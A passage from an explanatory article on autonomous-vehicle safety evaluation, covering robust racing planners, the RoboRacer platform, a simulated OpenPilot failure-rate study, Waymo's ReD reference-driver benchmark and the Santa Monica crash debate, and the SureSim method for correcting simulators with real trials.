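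Sinha and colleagues tested this in 400 simulated races per setting against the ten prototypes. In the table, close calls are the share of readings with a time-to-collision under half a second. The win rates have standard errors of about 2.5 percentage points.

| Robustness (ρ/8) | Close calls, fixed belief | Wins, fixed belief | Wins, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
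| 0.2 | 4.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.4 | 5.4% | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| 1.0 | 5.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |

At the top setting, the limit on q no longer has an effect, so the planner plans for the worst of the prototypes it sampled. With a fixed belief, this caution lowers the win rate from 59% to 50%. Updating the belief brings it back to 59%.

The researchers hypothesized that a robust, adaptive car could perform as well as a bolder one without sacrificing safety. The table supports the claim about performance. But they measured close calls only with a fixed belief, and they say that updating the belief makes the car more aggressive, so it is unknown how much of the safety gain remains when the car updates its belief.

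The method also worked against two opponents people had designed by other means. Over 180 races per opponent, updating the belief at the top robustness level raised the win rate from 48% to 72% against one and from 57% to 74% against the other. This is encouraging because neither opponent came from the population the car had prepared for, but two opponents are a small sample.

Identifying the opponent takes up much of the race. In simulation, the software needed about 15 seconds to do it, and the fastest drivers finish two laps in about 23. On real cars, it needed roughly four times as many observations, partly because the cars' position estimates were inaccurate and because glass and metal surfaces disturbed the laser scans. The cars sent each other their positions by radio, so they did not have to detect each other. The win rates come entirely from simulation. The real races involved a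 single pair of drivers and tested whether identification worked at all.

### RoboRacer today

The platform is now called RoboRacer. In *Advancing Autonomous Racing*, Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2025) describe much the same design, with a four-wheel-drive model car, a flat laser scanner and a Jetson computer. They compare eight simulators that researchers now use with it, including the one from O'Kelly's group. Others have taken over the teaching. Betz, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present a new course in *F1TENTH*, which Mangharam co-wrote but O'Kelly did not.

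Moving from simulation to even a small real car is still hard. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) took a simulator by O'Kelly and colleagues and fitted its tyre model to real measurements, but none of the driving policies they trained there worked on the physical car. They then trained on the car itself, on four tracks, and gave it 15 minutes on a fifth with 30 to 39% less grip. It averaged 10.44 seconds a lap, against 10.97 for the better of two conventional controllers, which had received only basic tuning. A person stood by with a button to stop the car. The car's small size makes it reasonable to train by trial and error at the limit of grip, which would be far more dangerous with a full-size car.

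### From small cars to full-size ones

O'Kelly and colleagues report that a laboratory in Modena extended the F1TENTH code to a full-size car, which could leave a car park, drive through roundabouts, stop at traffic lights and park itself. The laboratory had to add software for six cameras, a three-dimensional laser scanner and satellite positioning, and later replaced the robot operating system with one that kept time more reliably. The small car saved development time, but a result about its safety would not apply to a vehicle with different sensors and timing.

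Small cars reproduce only part of the physics of full-size ones. *FormulaZero* compares its cars' scaled speeds to those of Formula One, which makes sense if speed shrinks in proportion to length, but gravity stays the same. The highest speed at which a car can hold a bend is about √(μgr), where μ is the tyres' grip, g is gravity and r is the radius. With the same grip, a car can take a bend with a tenth of the radius at about a third of the speed, and it gets through in about a third of the time. Small cars are therefore a demanding test of quick decisions, but they do not reproduce how a heavy vehicle moves.

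Tyres add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on the surface, so engineers have to measure it again on each new track. In *BAYESRACE*, Jain, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) start from a simple model that needs only the car's mass and centre of gravity, then learn a correction from driving data. They tested this only in simulations of small cars.

The largest gap is in what the experiments measure. A race takes place on a closed, mapped track without pedestrians or junctions, usually against one opponent at most. Lap times and win rates also provide little information about rare failures, as the two simulated racers in the 2020 sampling paper showed. Four hundred races are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 100,000.

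O'Kelly and his co-authors suggested in 2019 that a fleet of small cars could act out traffic and generate data for statistical claims about safety more cheaply than full-size cars. This would test software with real sensor noise and delays. But the fleet would still drive according to someone's model of traffic, so P0 could still be inaccurate.

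## Testing commercial systems at Trustworthy AI and Waymo

O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and Justin Norden founded Trustworthy AI to sell the kind of risk estimate O'Kelly and Sinha had worked on as doctoral students. A copy of the company's website lists Sinha as president, Norden as chief executive and O'Kelly as chief technology officer, with John Duchi and Russ Tedrake as advisers. The company's software connected to a customer's own simulator, searched for failures and ranked them. It needed only one number, the safety score, from each simulated drive, so a manufacturer could have a car tested without revealing how the car's software worked.

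Waymo bought Trustworthy AI in 2021, and Sinha joined Waymo that July, according to The Org's career profile *Aman Sinha*. Norden, who has a medical degree, went into venture capital and invests in digital health, according to MedCity News' *Justin Norden*.

### The OpenPilot test

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2019), the three founders, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, estimated how often OpenPilot would fail on a highway. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI, a company the founders had no connection to. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. By 2019 it was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles.

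OpenPilot had never run in a simulator, and parts of it worked only on Comma AI's hardware. The founders built a modified version that takes its images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, instead of the car's camera. They synchronized its clock with the simulator's and made its control programs run in a fixed order so that they could repeat a drive.

The scene was a one-kilometre stretch of highway with six cars, one of them driven by OpenPilot, and each drive lasted at most ten seconds. P0 varied the weather and the cars' starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour came from the same kind of imitation network as in the 2018 paper. The safety measure was again the smallest time-to-collision, but the founders now measured it between the outlines of the cars, so a crash scored zero. A drive counted as a failure if its score fell below 0.1 seconds, which covered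 crashes and very near misses.

About one drive in 10,000 failed. At roughly 20 metres per second, a ten-second drive covers 200 metres, so 10,000 drives cover 2,000 kilometres. That gives the paper's headline figure of one failure per 1,250 miles.

The founders reached this estimate in two stages. They first used multilevel splitting to find a set of failures, which reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with naive Monte Carlo. They then trained a normalizing flow on those failures and used it for importance sampling. This made the variance about 100 times smaller than with naive Monte Carlo, which would therefore need about 100 times as many simulations for the same precision. The comparison is fairer than the one in the 2018 paper because it counts the runs spent on the search. The check on accuracy is weaker because the reference value came from about 160,000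 naive runs, which at this rate means around 16 failures, too few to reveal a moderate bias.

Most of the failures involved direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported very high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of that warning. It relied on the best estimate of the car's position, which had jumped forward, and accelerated into the car. The crash is a good argument for black-box testing of the whole system, because neither module failed badly by itself. Testing either one alone would have missed the fault, as would a proof about the planner.

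### What the OpenPilot rate leaves out

The simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles does not measure how often cars with OpenPilot crash on the road. Most of those cars also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and the founders note that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. They also left out the system that switches OpenPilot off when the driver looks away. Most importantly, the simulation had no driver to take over. At that simulated rate, OpenPilot's first 10 million miles would have included about 8,000 failures, yet the founders knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Near misses rarely make the news, but attentive drivers, radar and easier traffic probably account for much of the difference.

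The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that it rains in about 42% of the simulated drives under P0. Few highways are that wet, and rain was one of the main causes of failure, so a drier P0 would probably have given a lower failure rate.

The founders were also selling this kind of testing. The company's website promoted the study as the first independent evaluation of a complete system on the road and carried an endorsement that cited the "Comma work". The study was independent of Comma AI, but its authors stood to gain if the method looked efficient and the product seemed to need testing. OpenPilot and CARLA are both open source, so others can repeat the test.

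### Choosing harder examples for training

At Waymo, O'Kelly and Sinha worked on a related idea for training driving policies. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that most recorded driving is easy. In about half of a sample they inspected, Waymo's car was the only road user moving. They trained a model to predict which ten-second recordings would lead to collisions or near misses in simulation, then used its scores to train a new driving policy on more of the hard cases. With 10% of the data, this policy collided about 15% less often than one trained on everything, though its collision rate of 1.25% of simulated ten-second drives, down from 1.46%, was still far too high for the road. Training on the hardest cases alone made the policy worse at easy driving. The best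 overall results came from starting with an even mix and gradually adding more hard cases.

### A model of how people avoid crashes

Engineers need a benchmark for how often a car crashes in simulation, and one option is a simulated human driver in the same situation. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) presents such a driver, developed by Delft University of Technology and Waymo. O'Kelly is one of seven authors, and his only credited contribution is reviewing and editing the text. Julian Schumann wrote the software and Johan Engström conceived the project.

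The model draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts so as to keep its expected surprise low. "Surprise" here has a special meaning, because the agent expects what it prefers. A driver prefers to stay in lane, keep up speed and not crash, so an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line is surprising in this sense. The simulated driver repeats four steps:

1. It updates its belief about where the other car is and how fast it is moving. It works from the angle that the car takes up in its field of view and from how quickly that angle grows.
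2. It predicts many possible paths for the other car. At first it favours paths that obey the rules of the road, but it relaxes this assumption once the other driver breaks a rule.
3. It adds up the surprise that its current plan would bring. Below a set threshold, it keeps the plan and extends it slightly.
4. Once the total reaches the threshold, it looks for a new manoeuvre. It uses the cross-entropy method to search a limited number of plans and picks the one with the lowest expected surprise.

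The first step explains why people react late to a distant car. If a car of width w is at distance d and the gap is closing at speed v, the angle the car takes up in the driver's view grows at a rate of about wv/d². Doubling the distance cuts this rate to a quarter, and below a certain rate the simulated driver does not notice the growth.

In one run, the simulated driver follows a car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind. The car in front brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise to change its plan. Moving its foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so it begins to slow down 1.4 seconds after the other car.

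### How well the model matches people

The researchers tuned the model by hand to fit two scenarios. In the first, the car in front brakes suddenly. The model's reaction times grew with the distance between the cars, and it braked harder in more urgent situations. Both patterns match earlier studies of human drivers.

The second scenario came from a driving simulator in Leeds, where an oncoming car swerved into the participant's lane. When the car cut across at a steep angle, most participants escaped towards the opposite lane, and when it came only partly across, they steered towards the shoulder. At a medium angle neither way out was clear, and most participants crashed. The model reproduced all three outcomes and crashed in 82% of the medium-angle runs. It was less accurate on timing, and in the partial incursion it typically steered at least half a second later than the participants did.

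The third scenario is the best test of the model because the researchers kept the same settings. A car on the right turns into the driver's lane at a junction without giving way. In a Canadian simulator study, people usually avoided a car that pulled away from a standstill but often hit one that turned without stopping. The model did the same, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is impressive, although Schumann and colleagues did write the relevant traffic rules into each scenario separately, including the rule about giving way at this junction. The human data were also limited to 26 first responses for each version.

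The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted too quickly and avoided junction crashes that people had. Without uncertainty about the other car's path, it avoided every crash in the swerving and junction scenarios. People therefore seem to crash in these situations partly because they are reasonably unsure what the other driver will do.

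Active inference also gives value to actions that gather information, such as moving over to see past an obstacle. Removing this part of the model changed little except some reaction times in the first scenario. The researchers concede that without it, the model resembles an existing engineering method for planning under uncertainty. The results therefore support the individual mechanisms, such as the build-up of surprise, more than the theory that connects them.

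The model might also help build P0, because traffic recordings contain so few crashes. In the swerving scenario, Schumann and colleagues tried a network trained on recorded driving, and it matched people poorly. They suggest that their own model could help build simulated road users for safety tests, but it would need more work first. It currently assumes that other drivers do not react to its actions, and the researchers have compared it with people only in encounters with one other car.

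### A company's own benchmark

Waymo calls the model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. It describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent human driver. ReD follows an earlier model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also predicts what the person would do. Waymo (2022) said it compared its software with NIEON in urgent situations before removing the human driver in Phoenix and San Francisco, and had since used NIEON to evaluate new software.

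Waymo helped to write the test that it has to pass. Four of the paper's authors worked for the company, which also funded part of the research at Delft, and the techniques may be covered by US patent applications. Waymo's involvement matters because the model's settings determine how hard the test is. When the researchers let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the medium swerve fell from 82% to 52%. A car that crashed in 60% of those runs would do better than the first version of the simulated driver but worse than the second. The human data support the first version, but such data exist for only a few situations. They also come from a sample of people driving in a simulator, and someone still has to decide whether that driving counts as careful and competent.

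The paper went through peer review, and the code is available for non-commercial research, so outsiders can check how the model behaves. Waymo also says it is working with regulators and the standards body SAE on how to use such models.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, has a different objection. In *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), he welcomed NIEON as a demanding standard but called it half the story. A benchmark built on human crashes tests whether a car does better where people fail, but not whether it makes mistakes that people would avoid, such as becoming confused by traffic cones. The search methods in O'Kelly's earlier papers complement the benchmark because they look for the tested car's own failures, which makes them better suited to finding such mistakes.

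The dispute applies to a crash in January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo made this comparison before it announced ReD.

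Koopman replied in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have slowed down during the school drop-off or taken another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. Missy Cummings, a former federal adviser on vehicle safety, asked Waymo to release the video. Koopman's point is strong, because a comparison that begins when the child appears leaves out whether the car was already going too fast.

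Waymo says ReD can also model a driver who anticipates danger. ReD builds on Engström, Wei and colleagues' *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, a paper O'Kelly co-wrote about how drivers adapt to uncertainty, for example when something blocks their view. But all three comparisons with human data start with another driver's sudden mistake, so they offer little evidence about whether ReD can model anticipation. The published model also isn't ready for a case like Santa Monica. Schumann and colleagues say it needs further visual cues to represent how people notice something moving across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

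### SureSim: correcting a simulator with real trials

O'Kelly has also worked on the gap between simulation and reality for robot arms. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SureSim. O'Kelly and Anushri Dixit of the University of California, Los Angeles, are credited as equal advisers. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a few real measurements to correct many easily obtained predictions.

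The researchers run a small number of trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same set-up. Write Yᵢ for the real score in trial i and Fᵢ for the simulated one. They then run many more simulations without real counterparts. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated real score = average of (Yᵢ − Fᵢ) over the n paired trials + average of F over the N further simulations.

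Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of the paired trials in reality and 70% in simulation. The average gap is −0.10. If it succeeds in 72% of the further simulations, the estimate is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. This is slightly higher than the 0.60 from the real trials alone because the robot did better in the further simulations than in the paired ones, which suggests that the paired trials happened to be a little harder than average.

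The real trials correct the simulator's average error, but the simulator must still tend to give high scores where the real robot does well. With enough simulations, the method beats real trials alone only if the gap between real and simulated scores, Y − F, varies less from trial to trial than the real score Y. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

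The experiments fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave the robot partial credit for steps such as grasping an object. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. With 60 paired trials, the correlation was 0.72 and SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise result. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.

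The researchers then repeated the second test with the same simulator but without one of the four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than real trials alone. The robot did well from the three remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that were left. A simulator that is good enough for one question can therefore be useless for a very similar one, and engineers need paired trials to find out whether it is.

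SureSim's margin of error is guaranteed to be valid even for small samples, provided that the paired trials and the further simulations are random draws from the same range of situations. In the experiments with the real robot, the additional objects came from a separate online library, which raises a version of the P0 problem. If those objects were easier to pick up than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials would not reveal the error.

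The method also estimates average performance, not the risk of rare failures. Sixty real trials would almost certainly include no rare failures, so the correction would contain no information about them.
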